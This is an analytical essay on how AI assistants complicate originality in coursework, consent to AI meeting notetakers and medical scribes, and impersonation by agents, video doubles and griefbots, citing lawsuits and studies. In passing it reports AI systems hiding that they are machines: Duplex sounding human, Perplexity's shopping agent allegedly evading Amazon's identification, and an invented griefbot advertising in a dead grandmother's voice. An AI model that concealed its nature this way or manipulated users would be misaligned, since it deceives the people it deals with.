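Rules on using AI for outlines differ even within a single university. Oxford's template permits "suggested structures/outlines/headings", but it also quotes the English faculty, which forbids students to use AI for the "conception and structure" of their arguments. The IB allows students only one set of written comments on a draft and wants the teacher to write them, so its objection to AI feedback has little to do with originality. A student on a British business course, who had used ChatGPT more extensively, argued that this was no different from asking a teacher and that their own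 teacher had helped too seldom. The exam board gave no marks for the affected parts.

It is hard to say where correcting a text ends and rewriting it begins. The University of Nottingham's *Quality Manual* lets a proofreader, "whether it is a person or software", identify spelling and basic grammar errors if the department permits it, but changing the structure may lead to a charge of plagiarism. The IB's guidance describes help with grammar and sentence construction as "generally acceptable" unless the task awards marks for them, but its summary table lists the same help as not acceptable for IB assessment.

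The IB also considers a student who has an assistant write a model essay and then puts it into his own words. It says this is not acceptable, but suggests that the teacher question him about the content. If he clearly understands it, he may submit the essay without penalty. If he doesn't, the teacher can treat the same essay as plagiarism.

Much of this variation makes sense if the rules depend on which skill an assessment tests. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) takes that approach and accepts that using AI may be part of the skill in some qualifications. Some tasks in Oxford's template require students to generate a first draft with AI and then criticize and revise it. The IB forbids machine translation in its assessments because universities and employers will assume that a student with its certificate can work in the language of the assessment.

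### Writing in a living author's style

Outside school, people often want something openly derivative, such as a retirement poem in the manner of a living poet. A style is a set of habits that runs through a writer's work, such as how long her sentences are, which words recur, and what she notices or leaves out. Copyright usually treats these habits like ideas, so it protects her sentences but lets others use her style. Writers learn by imitation, and if a novelist could own a habit such as writing short declarative sentences, many later writers would be infringing on her rights.

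Language models can now imitate authors very well. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared professionally trained writers with language models at emulating acclaimed authors. General readers preferred the models' versions. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models had only a prompt to work from, but they preferred the models' versions after the researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the authors' books.

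*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) suggests a reason. The correlation between experts' ratings of quality and their ratings of stylistic fidelity was 0.64 for prompted models but only 0.39 for fine-tuned ones. Experts had probably been reacting to clichés and purple prose that marked the prompted models' text as machine-written, and fine-tuning removed many of these.

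Authors have reasons to object, and the rule about style does not address them. The best imitations came from models trained on their own books, and those imitations can compete with them for readers. A human imitator could always do the same, but only after much reading and practice, and for one author at a time. After learning that they had preferred the machine's prose, many of the writers in the 2026 experiment shifted from valuing the text itself to valuing the process and intention behind it.

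A labelled imitation need not copy a sentence or claim false credit, yet it may still harm someone. In coursework it tends to be the other way round, with a false claim and no identifiable author who has lost anything. (An imitation that readers take for the poet's own work raises the separate problem of impersonation.)

### Good stories that resemble one another

Most users don't name an author, so they get the model's default output. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment, published in 2024 by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which people wrote stories with or without plot ideas from a generative model. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, but those stories were also significantly more similar to one another. The paper also cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to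 a collection as GPT-4 essays did.

Some of this loss of variety may come from how people used the models. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten different AI personas, and attributed the loss to giving everyone the same setup. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that variety fell as more people adopted the same agent. Varied agents and closer collaboration on the details helped preserve it.

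Researchers disagree about how similar different models' answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied more than 70 models and reported heavy repetition within and between them. The researchers asked 25 of the models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and the answers formed two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models on 12 topics, collecting 750 answers per topic, and found more than two clusters every time. It also objects that the original study had no human answers for comparison. People might also repeat certain metaphors for time, such as a river.

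Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories from ten models with stories people had posted to a Reddit writing forum, using human judges and three automatic methods to assess how similar the narratives were. The models' stories resembled one another more than the human stories did. Telling the models what to avoid, or raising the setting that makes their word choice more random, did not meaningfully reduce the similarity. Because it includes a human comparison, this study is better evidence of sameness than the count of clusters, though it concerns stories that models wrote alone.

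None of the four senses quite covers this loss of variety. Thirty students could each choose carefully among an assistant's suggestions and hand in a good story without copying anyone, and their teacher could still find the stories monotonous as a group. When people worked separately, differences in what they had read and remembered made some variety likely, so a teacher who asked each student for original work could expect the stories to vary.

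### Strained or only unspecified

There is a good case that none of this strains the concept of originality. "Original" has several settled meanings, as "voice" did in the eulogy, and whoever sets the task can say which one applies. Oxford's English faculty may forbid what the template allows simply because it wants to assess how students build an argument, which need not involve any confusion about the word "own". Parents, tutors and friends also gave students too much help long before AI assistants existed.

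On the other side, some cases stay difficult even after an institution has defined its terms, which suggests that the old words no longer fit comfortably. New vocabulary also suggests this, but less strongly. *Implementing GenAI-Supported Learning in Software Engineering and Computer Science Education* (2026) describes how scholars adopted the term "AI-giarism" to show that definitions of plagiarism had to adapt, but a new term might only label a new method of cheating.

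Suppose the first student, planning her essay under the English faculty's rule, asks an assistant for three outlines, rejects two, reverses the order of the third and writes every sentence herself. One teacher says the structure is hers because she chose it and changed it. Another says it isn't hers because she didn't think of it. They agree on the facts and the rule, but her mark depends on whether the structure counts as hers. Before assistants, a student who chose between three structures had usually had to think of them first, so judging by effort and judging by choice seldom led to different conclusions.

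That disagreement meets the test for strain, but it applies to fewer cases than the arguments about coursework suggest. If a rule doesn't say whether "own work" means the wording, the argument or both, the institution can add a sentence that does. The concept is strained in the middle cases, where a student selects and revises material that she did not produce. The classmate's pasted paragraph is not one of these, because hardly anyone who knew how he got it would call it his own work.

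## What counts as consent to being recorded

The students' requests mainly affected their own marks. When a project manager tells an assistant "Take notes in this meeting", she decides for everyone else there that they will be recorded, and some of them may not know it.

Taking notes used to mean that someone in the room listened, chose what mattered and wrote it down, while recording meant running a machine that kept every word. A note-taking assistant usually makes its notes from something very like a recording, so a manager who wanted only notes gets both.

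### From sound to summary

Otter.ai's notetaker joins Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet calls by itself and sends what it captures to Otter's servers, according to a complaint against the company summarized in Mondaq's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit*. A rival, Granola, allegedly captures sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers, so no extra name appears in the list of participants.

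Speech recognition then turns the sound into a transcript, and the software may also label the speakers. Otter allegedly does this with voiceprints, measurements of a voice that let a program recognize the same person in a later meeting. A language model writes the summary. The provider stores some or all of this material and may use it to train its models.

Software that saves the sound of a meeting has made a recording. But a product can also transcribe speech as it arrives and delete the sound. Nobody can then play the meeting back, but anyone with the transcript can quote exactly what a colleague said about a client. Being quoted exactly is mostly what people fear from a recording, so for them a word-for-word transcript is no better. A five-line summary is much closer to notes, and a long summary full of quotations is an ordinary borderline case.

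It is harder to say who makes the recording. The manager switched the assistant on, the provider's computers do the recording, and her employer may have set the software to join every meeting. This question didn't arise with dictaphones, because the manufacturer didn't receive the tape.

### One-party and all-party consent

A one-party rule lets anyone taking part in a conversation record it without telling the others, while an all-party rule requires everyone to agree. The US federal Wiretap Act generally follows the one-party rule. *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) counts eleven states with an all-party rule, though lists differ, partly because some states treat telephone calls and face-to-face conversations differently.

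Most of the lawsuits rely on California's Invasion of Privacy Act. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) explains two of its provisions. Section 632 bans eavesdropping on or recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. Section 631 bans intercepting communications in transit, so a provider that deletes the audio afterwards may still have broken the law.

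The statute protects only "confidential" conversations, which excludes many. In the Otter case, the judge accepted that a plaintiff's call with a medical professional about "deeply personal medical information" could qualify, but rejected the same claim from two people who had described their conversations only as private or sensitive. The statute also excludes conversations that the speakers could reasonably expect someone to overhear or record. As notetakers become more common, people have more reason to expect one, so the law may protect fewer of their conversations even though they have not agreed to be recorded.

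A one-party rule doesn't always protect the manager's provider either. The federal exception doesn't apply if the interception is done in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as invading someone's privacy). Otter argued that its purpose was commercial, but the judge answered that "committing a tort and seeking a profit are not mutually exclusive", according to National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?*.

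### The user's tool or a third party

Whichever rule applies, a court has to decide who the parties to the conversation are. The manager is a party, so she can't be eavesdropping on her own meeting. If the assistant is only her tool, its provider isn't eavesdropping either, but if the provider is a third party, it needs separate consent.

American judges have used two tests to decide whether a software provider is its client's tool or a third party. The extension test comes from *Graham v. Noom* (2021), in which a court treated a provider as an extension of its client because the provider used the data only to serve that client. Under the capability test, a provider is a third party if it is *able* to use the data for its own purposes, whether or not it does. Suppose a provider stores meeting recordings for its customers and promises to train on them only with the customer's permission. Until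 a customer gives that permission, the provider looks like a tool under the first test and a third party under the second.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, the plaintiffs had phoned companies such as Verizon, which used a Google product for customer service. National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025) describes a virtual agent that talks to callers and can pass a transcript to a human colleague. Google argued that it did not train on the calls without its business customers' consent, and that the complaint did not allege that it had. In February 2025 the judge let the case go ahead because she considered it enough that Google could use the data (Goodwin, 2025). She reasoned that Google's terms gave it a conditional right to use the data, and that it would be illogical to reserve a right to do something it couldn't do (Top Class Actions, 2025).

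Another judge in the same district chose the capability test that August, in a case about a voice assistant that took a woman's pizza order for Domino's. According to Duane Morris, the customer also alleged that the provider had actually used such calls to improve its product.

In the Otter ruling of 13 August 2026, the judge let the main recording and voiceprint claims proceed but dismissed the computer-access claims and most of the common-law privacy claims. Otter had argued that its notetaker was an invited participant and the host's own recording tool. The judge distinguished it from the software in *Graham* because Otter allegedly kept the conversations and trained its models on them. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true, and National Law Review's *When AI Takes Notes* points out that the ruling doesn't establish that Otter broke any law. Some commentators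 nevertheless wrote that the court had held Otter to be an eavesdropper.

The capability test could count nearly every company that stores data on its own servers as a third party, since almost any of them could use the data. The extension test depends on what the provider does after the meeting, which the other people in the meeting can't see. The capability test better reflects a speaker's worry that a stranger has her words and is free to do something with them.

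The dispute between the tests shows that the concept of an eavesdropper is under strain. An eavesdropper used to be an outsider whom nobody in the conversation had invited and who listened for his own reasons. The host invites Otter's notetaker, but Otter allegedly has its own reasons for listening. Judges could therefore agree on everything Otter did and still disagree about whether it is an eavesdropper, which determines whether it needs everyone's consent.

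### Where the lawsuits stand

The Google case had shrunk considerably by December 2026. *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that in October the judge dismissed the claims about calls to Home Depot and sent the plaintiffs who had called Verizon, Uber and Discover to private arbitration. The Otter case continues after its August ruling. The Granola case began in July, and the complaint cites the company's own advertising, which Holland & Knight's *The Wave Continues To Build* quotes as "Other people in the room won't know it's there". Granola can notify other participants, but only if the customer turns the notices on.

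Providers have won other cases. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, about the Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet. The plaintiffs had described what Gemini could read but not what it had read. According to the law blog Inside Class Actions, this didn't show the concrete harm a federal court requires before it will hear a case. The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint. In January an Illinois court dismissed a claim about software that analysed calls to a dentist's office, because federal law exempts some interception in the ordinary course of business.

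*Thele* and *Ambriz* answer different questions, though they seem to contradict each other. A provider may be a third party because it is able to use the data, even if it hasn't harmed anyone. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argued that the harm requirement could end the capability test, citing an appeals court's ruling that a woman suffered no concrete harm when software tracked her clicks on a pet-supply website. The Otter judge wasn't persuaded by the comparison to that case. The appeals court had likened the tracking to a shop assistant watching customers, and she thought a recording of someone talking to a doctor was completely different.

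Doctors' own use of these tools has led to lawsuits too. Jose Saucedo discovered from his medical notes that a clinic run by Sharp HealthCare in San Diego had recorded his appointment in July 2025. The clinic used Abridge, an assistant that drafts notes from what doctor and patient say. According to KPBS (2025), his lawsuit claims that the audio went to Abridge's servers, where company employees could review it, and that the notes stated that he had been told about the recording and "consented". He says neither happened. If he is right, he didn't consent by anyone's criterion and the chart is false, so the case doesn't strain the concept of consent.

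Saucedo's case was still open in spring 2026, when patients brought a similar one against Sutter Health and MemorialCare over the same product. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* notes that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for asking permission. Asking takes a few seconds, and clinicians have good reasons to want the tool. Becker's Hospital Review cites a study of 263 clinicians in which burnout among those in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after thirty days with such an assistant. (It was a before-and-after comparison, so other causes may have contributed.)

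California's legislature has left these questions to the courts. A bill introduced in 2025 would have stopped private lawsuits over recordings made for a commercial business purpose. Fenwick reports that this version stalled, and that the much narrower bill the legislature passed in 2026 doesn't affect the recording provisions.

### What consent requires

A person's consent can satisfy a recording statute even if she hasn't agreed to much. Consent in the fuller sense requires that she know what she is agreeing to, have a real choice, agree to a particular purpose, and be able to change her mind later. European data protection law sets similar conditions.

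Courts often accept weak evidence of knowledge. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed claims that Meta had collected data about people's purchases from an online pharmacy, because those people had agreed to Meta's terms of service and privacy policy. National Law Review's *Terms and Conditions Apply* (2026) concedes that most people barely read such terms. People accepted terms without knowing what they contained long before AI assistants existed, but the problem is worse in a meeting, because a manager's colleagues may never have seen her provider's terms, let alone accepted them as the Meta users had.

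Assistants cause the most new trouble for the condition about purpose. A woman who rang a Chipotle restaurant heard that her call "will be recorded". She says she wasn't told that another company, SoundHound, had answered it and would use it to improve its models. Google took the opposite view in its own case, arguing in October 2026 that callers' consent to recording outweighs any allegedly improper use afterwards (Eslinger, 2026, *Google Says Consent Bars Claim Calls Illicitly Recorded For AI*). When a recording served only to settle disputes about an order, agreeing to the recording was almost the same decision as agreeing to its use. Now that these are separate decisions, people who know exactly what SoundHound does could still disagree about whether the caller consented. A clearer announcement would remove most of the difficulty.

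#### A bot in the participant list

A visible bot partly meets the first condition. Everyone can see that something is taking notes, but they can't learn about voiceprints or training from its name. Otter's policy makes customers responsible for getting permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties", and the plaintiffs object that few participants see that policy.

Whether the other people in a meeting have a choice about being recorded depends on who they are. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers have begun removing AI notetakers before meetings start. A trainee in her second week is unlikely to do that when her manager has brought the notetaker. If she stays and says nothing, the manager may take her silence for agreement.

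Whether a person can withdraw consent during a recording depends on the product. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* explains that some notetakers let every participant pause the transcription, while others leave the settings to the host. Pausing does not delete what the provider already holds. According to the software vendor Glacis, when Saucedo complained, Sharp allegedly told him that the audio would stay on the provider's servers for about thirty days and that nobody could delete it sooner. Removing his words from a model trained on them would be even harder.

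#### Glasses and pendants

Smart glasses and recording pendants do worse on every condition. A dinner guest may not recognize the pendant as a recorder, or notice the small light that some glasses show while they film. If she does notice, she can leave or ask her host to take the device off, though either may spoil the evening, and people at the next table don't have even those options.

The recording's purpose is also undefined, unlike that of a meeting with an agenda, because many people wear a recording device so that they can later search for things they didn't expect to need. The guest has no account with the provider, so she would have to ask the host to delete her words.

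Smart speakers raised some of these problems earlier. In October 2026 a court approved a $68 million settlement over claims that Google's devices had recorded private conversations after mistaking other sounds for "Hey Google". National Law Review's *Hey Google, That'll Be 68 Million!* reports that the settlement covers users and members of their households. Most will get between $2 and $10. The settlement doesn't decide who was right, but it treats people who merely lived with the device as having grounds for complaint. Those speakers were supposed to record only on command, whereas people may wear a pendant because it records all the time.

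#### A friend's messages

A friend sends a user a dozen late-night messages about leaving her husband. The user pastes them into a chat and asks how to reply. Recording law hardly applies, because the messages were addressed to the user, who already has them.

By the four conditions, the friend has consented to nothing. She doesn't know, had no choice, set no purpose and can't withdraw. Yet many people would see little wrong with it, particularly if the user removes the names and the provider doesn't keep the text. People have always shown such messages to a sister and asked for advice, and they rarely got permission for that either. So a lack of consent can't be all that makes sharing wrong. (If the assistant also remembers the friend's troubles in later conversations, that is a further question.)

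### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers another way to judge these cases. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, rather than secrecy or control over information. If a patient tells her doctor about her drinking, the doctor may tell a specialist, but he violates her privacy if he tells her employer the same thing.

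Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. Consent is only one possible term; others include confidentiality, as with a doctor, and exchange, as when friends confide in each other. Asking the sister for help seems acceptable because the terms between close friends usually allow asking someone discreet.

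Her account gives fairly clear answers in several of the earlier cases. A summary that goes only to the people at the meeting follows the usual norm for minutes. If the provider uses a trainee's voice to build a product, the information has a new recipient and a new purpose, and nothing about a project meeting permits either. The diners at the next table also have a complaint, even though they were talking in public. They could expect someone to overhear them and forget about it, but not to keep a searchable transcript.

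Nissenbaum's questions help less when the setting has no norm for the new practice. Pasting a friend's messages into an assistant sends them to nobody if the assistant is a tool, like a notebook, but passes a confidence to a company if the provider counts as a recipient. Her questions show why it matters whether the provider is a recipient, but they don't settle it, and the judges disagree over much the same question.

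Nissenbaum gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt, but she thinks a new practice can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Whether medical scribes do is partly a question of evidence. Doctors may listen better when they aren't typing, but patients who know about the microphone may leave something out. That risk is probably greater in therapy, where some clinicians already use these tools. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that Kaiser Permanente's rollout of Abridge included mental health providers. People who agree about how information flows in a therapist's office may still disagree about whether better listening matters more than what patients leave out.

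### Notes by hand

Someone could object that minutes don't warrant this much concern, since nobody has ever needed permission to write down what colleagues say in a meeting. A good shorthand writer can take down every word and keep her notebook for forty years. If she doesn't need consent, it is hard to see why a manager with a faster method should.

The objection is right about the summary. Colleagues have no general claim to stop others from writing down what they decided, and a company could hardly function if they had one. The objection is also right that a complete record can be fairer than one person's notes, especially to someone whose contributions the note-taker tends to miss.

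Nobody asked for consent to take handwritten notes, partly because such notes are limited. Most people write down a fraction of what they hear, others can see them doing it, and a colleague can plausibly say the notes are wrong. The notes also stay in a notebook unless someone copies them. A shorthand writer can take down much more of what is said, which is why organizations usually introduce her at the start.

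How far the objection applies to an assistant therefore depends on its design. One that runs on the manager's own computer, deletes the sound and keeps half a page of decisions is close enough to taking notes by hand that telling people about it is mostly good manners. That comparison hardly applies to an assistant that sends everyone's voice to a company for training, and the manager can't consent to that for her colleagues. She can still tell them what the software keeps and who gets it, and offer to turn it off and take the notes herself.

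## When writing or speaking for someone becomes impersonation

The manager who turns off the notetaker might prefer to skip the meeting and have an AI assistant speak for her. Her colleagues could then disagree about whether it was standing in for her or impersonating her.

Impersonation has three criteria: someone presents himself as a particular person, lacks that person's authority to do so, and misleads somebody. A fraudster who rings a bank with a customer's name and date of birth meets all three, but several respectable practices meet only some of them. A solicitor who writes for a client acts by delegation, with the client's authority and under her own name. A ghostwriter writes as the client, with permission, and readers are mistaken about who chose the words but know that the client endorses them. A parodist has no permission but expects the audience to see the joke. In role-play,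 everyone present knows about the pretence, and a person who quotes someone says whose words they are.

In live conversation, these criteria usually led to the same judgment. People with permission had little reason to hide that they were speaking for someone else, and people who pretended to be someone else seldom had permission. But an assistant can have the user's full permission and still present itself as the user.

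| Request | Whom the assistant presents itself as | Authority | Who may be misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply I will send | Nobody; the user sends it herself | The user approves the exact words | The recipient, about who composed it |
| Answer my messages in my style while I sleep | The user | The user approves the task but not the words | The recipient, about whether the user has read anything |
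| Telephone the restaurant as me | The user, by voice | The user approves one booking | The staff, about who is calling and whether it is a person |
| Log in and buy under my account | The user, through her login | The user approves; the shop may not | The shop, about who is clicking |
| Attend a meeting as my video double | The user, by face and voice | The user approves her attendance but not each remark | Her colleagues, about whether she is there |
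| Talk to me as my late mother | The mother | The mother can no longer give it | Probably nobody |

### Replies while the user sleeps

The first request is only small-scale ghostwriting. Once the assistant sends replies overnight, it impersonates the manager, because her friend receives a message under her name that the manager has never seen.

The manager did authorize this, but only once and for any message that might arrive. She was probably thinking of dinner invitations. If a cousin asks at midnight to stay for two weeks and the assistant says yes, the manager can fairly claim that she never agreed to that, and the cousin can fairly reply that she did. It is hard to consent to a particular purpose without knowing what people will ask for next.

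The friend has not consented, and experiments suggest that she would mind. In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance*, Liu, Kang and Wei (2024) asked 208 adults to imagine a close friend named Taylor. Each wrote to Taylor about burnout, a conflict with a colleague or an approaching birthday, and received a reply. The researchers told some participants that Taylor had revised the reply alone, some that an AI system had helped, and some that another person had. Participants told about the AI thought that Taylor had made less effort, and they were less satisfied with the friendship and less certain of it.

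They reacted in much the same way to help from another person, so they seem to have objected to Taylor handing over part of the work, regardless of who helped. But Taylor was imaginary and had written a first draft, so a friend who learned that the manager had been asleep would have more reason to object.

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 219 pairs of people discussed a policy question by text. Both partners, one or neither could tap suggested replies, and those who had the suggestions used them for about one message in seven. People rated their partners more favourably when the partners used the suggestions, but less favourably when they suspected them of doing so. Users therefore have some reason to let an assistant write for them and not say so, which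 is a problem for anyone hoping they will disclose it voluntarily.

### A telephone call to a restaurant

When Google demonstrated its booking assistant Duplex in 2018, the system phoned a hair salon, said "um" where a person might, and asked for an appointment "for a client". It spoke as somebody acting for its user, so it did not impersonate her, but the person who answered apparently thought it was human. After criticism, Google said the system would identify itself.

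An assistant that phones a restaurant as the manager gives her name as its own. What she authorized is clearer than in the overnight case, because she asked for one table for four at eight o'clock. The restaurant gets the customer it expected, so being misled about the caller may not harm it. The staff might still want to know that the caller is a machine, because a machine can hold tables at twenty restaurants while its user decides where to eat.

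Disclosure rules deal more with whether a caller is a machine than with whose name it uses. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Since 2019 California has banned using undisclosed bots online to mislead people into buying something or voting a certain way, but that ban does not cover a telephone booking. IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?* recounts how robocalls imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats to skip their primary in January 2024. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the American law on unwanted calls.

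An assistant that opens a call to a restaurant with "I'm an AI system, calling for Anna" is not impersonating anyone, because it has said what it is and whom it is acting for, as a secretary would.

### Shopping under a customer's account

An assistant that logs in to an online shop for a user may need the shop's permission as well as the user's. American law distinguished the two permissions before AI agents existed. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a 2016 ruling that Facebook could shut another company out of its systems even though Facebook's users had willingly given that company their passwords.

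The main dispute about AI agents concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can find and order goods. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognize the assistant and block it. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" identification, and sued a few days later. Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025) summarizes the allegation as Perplexity disguising its agent as a human user.

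Perplexity defended the practice on principle, writing in a post quoted in *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025) that "your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you" because it visits a site with the user's credentials, permissions and rights. Amazon answered that companies buying on a customer's behalf should "operate openly" and accept a shop's refusal, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

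If Amazon is misled here, it is misled about very little. The account, card and delivery address are the customer's, and she wants the goods. Amazon knows whose order it is but not whether she or an AI agent placed it. That difference still matters commercially. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's own remark that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

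A district judge barred Comet's assistant from Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was accessing the store and that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers who used such a browser criminals.

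The ruling fits poorly with Perplexity's own argument. AI Central's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant* quotes the company as saying that software used to be a tool, "like a wrench", but is now also becoming labour, "an assistant, an employee, an agent". Perplexity appealed to the customer's right to hire help, but it won because the ruling treated its assistant as a tool. An employee would have counted as a person under the statute, and a shop can ask an employee to identify herself.

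The judges said they were not setting general rules for AI agents. They decided who accessed Amazon's computers, not whether the assistant had deceived anybody, and they left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service against customers. Ropes & Gray points out that the result might differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one that contacts a shop from its maker's own servers. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman draws a comparison with an older case about an online video recorder, in which a court held that customers made the copies because they pressed the button. He adds that if the user is the one who acts, Amazon may be able to sue the user.

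The appeals court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, partly because it does not identify itself while browsing (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On 1 December a judge narrowed the amended complaint but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

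### A double in a video meeting

A video double of the manager shows her face and speaks in her voice, which gives her colleagues more evidence that she is present than Amazon gets from a login. Fraudsters in Hong Kong used the same technique to imitate a company's executives in a video conference. IBTimes UK reports that an employee authorized transfers of roughly HK$200 million. An authorized double could look exactly like a fraudulent one to the people on the call, and they would have no way to check whether it was authorized.

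Lawmakers call such a double a digital replica. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* (2024) defines the term as a recording that technology has created or altered "to realistically but falsely depict an individual". HHR Art Law notes that this includes authorized replicas. The manager's double shows her saying things she did not say, so it would be a replica even though she asked for it. The Office recommended a federal law against knowingly distributing *unauthorized* replicas of anyone, famous or not.

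The US Senate's NO FAKES bill takes up that idea. It would give everyone a right to control highly realistic, computer-generated replicas that are identifiable as their own voice or appearance, in performances they never gave or that someone has fundamentally altered. Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* lists exclusions for news, parody and criticism, and describes a takedown procedure. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 and sent it to the full Senate. Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026) reports that three Republican senators nevertheless raised free-speech concerns, including Ted Cruz, who asked for protection for political satire.

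Denmark's culture minister introduced a similar bill, L 49, on 8 October 2026. It would generally ban publishing a realistic imitation of a person's appearance, voice or movements without their consent, and whoever publishes one would have to prove that consent. Satire would be exempt unless it is seriously dangerous misinformation. RTV Slon's *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana* reports that parliament held the first reading on 22 October and sent the bill to committee, and that the government wants it in force on 1 January 2027. A closed project meeting is probably not publication, so the Danish rule might not cover the manager's double.

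The laws differ over whether anyone has to be misled. According to Darik News' *Дания въвежда закон за защита на лицата и гласовете на хората*, France bans sharing an AI-generated likeness without consent only where its artificial nature is neither obvious nor stated, so a clear label makes sharing it lawful (sexual images are subject to separate rules). The definition in the American bill depends on realism and identity, so a label doesn't affect whether a likeness meets it. COMMUNIA (2026) describes the European Commission's objection that an earlier Danish draft required a likelihood of confusion, which the labels required by the AI Act might remove. A person could then lose protection against a deepfake because its maker had labelled it as AI-generated.

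French law is closer to the ordinary idea of impersonation, in which somebody has to be fooled. The American bill instead protects a person's control over her own face and voice, which can matter even when nobody believes the video is real.

However, it is difficult to exercise control in advance. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025, users could record their own likeness and choose whether only they, people they approved, mutual contacts or everyone could put it in videos. Within days, OpenAI also let them restrict the content, for example by ruling out political commentary. A user who had chosen "everyone" could not have foreseen what others would make her likeness do. The Danish bill addresses this by letting people withdraw consent for future publication, though IBTimes UK notes that contracts may limit the effect.

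### Talking to a late mother

If the manager asks an assistant to talk to her as her late mother, she knows she is talking to an AI, so she isn't being misled and the conversation resembles role-play. The difficulty is whether the assistant has the authority to speak for her mother, who cannot give permission and probably never considered the question.

The law can let somebody else give permission to use a person's likeness. Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Recommends the Creation of a Federal Right* explains that the Office recommended a right that would protect people during their lifetimes and was open to a limited period of protection after death. NO FAKES, the American bill, would extend protection for up to 70 years after death, and the Danish bill would extend it for 50. Under NO FAKES, a living person can license her likeness but cannot transfer the right to it, according to Mondaq's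 *Trademark Law Alert*. The right becomes transferable only when she dies, and her heirs can then make decisions about her likeness that she never made.

An heir's permission is weaker than the mother's own. The heir may be the daughter who wants the simulation, so she would be giving herself permission. If she has a brother who finds the idea unbearable, a rule about ownership can determine which of them decides, but not what their mother would have wanted. OpenAI faced a public version of this problem with Sora, which required living people's consent but allowed depictions of historical figures. In October 2025, OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained about disrespectful videos. It then let the estates of other public figures ask for the same treatment.

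In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) ask for consent from the living as well as the dead. They imagine three services. The first simulates a woman's grandmother and, after the free trial, starts recommending a food delivery company in the grandmother's voice. In the second, a dying mother leaves a simulation of herself for her eight-year-old son. In the third, an elderly man secretly buys a twenty-year subscription so that his adult children can talk to a simulation of him after his death. One daughter does not want the messages but cannot stop them because the contract was her father's.

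These cases are invented, so they cannot show how often simulations do harm, but they do show that the dead person's permission is not enough. The father agreed to everything without his daughter's consent, much as the manager authorized overnight replies that her friend never agreed to receive. The grandmother's case also weakens the comparison with role-play. Her granddaughter knows she is talking to software but may not know whose interests it serves when it mentions dinner.

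### Permission from the person imitated

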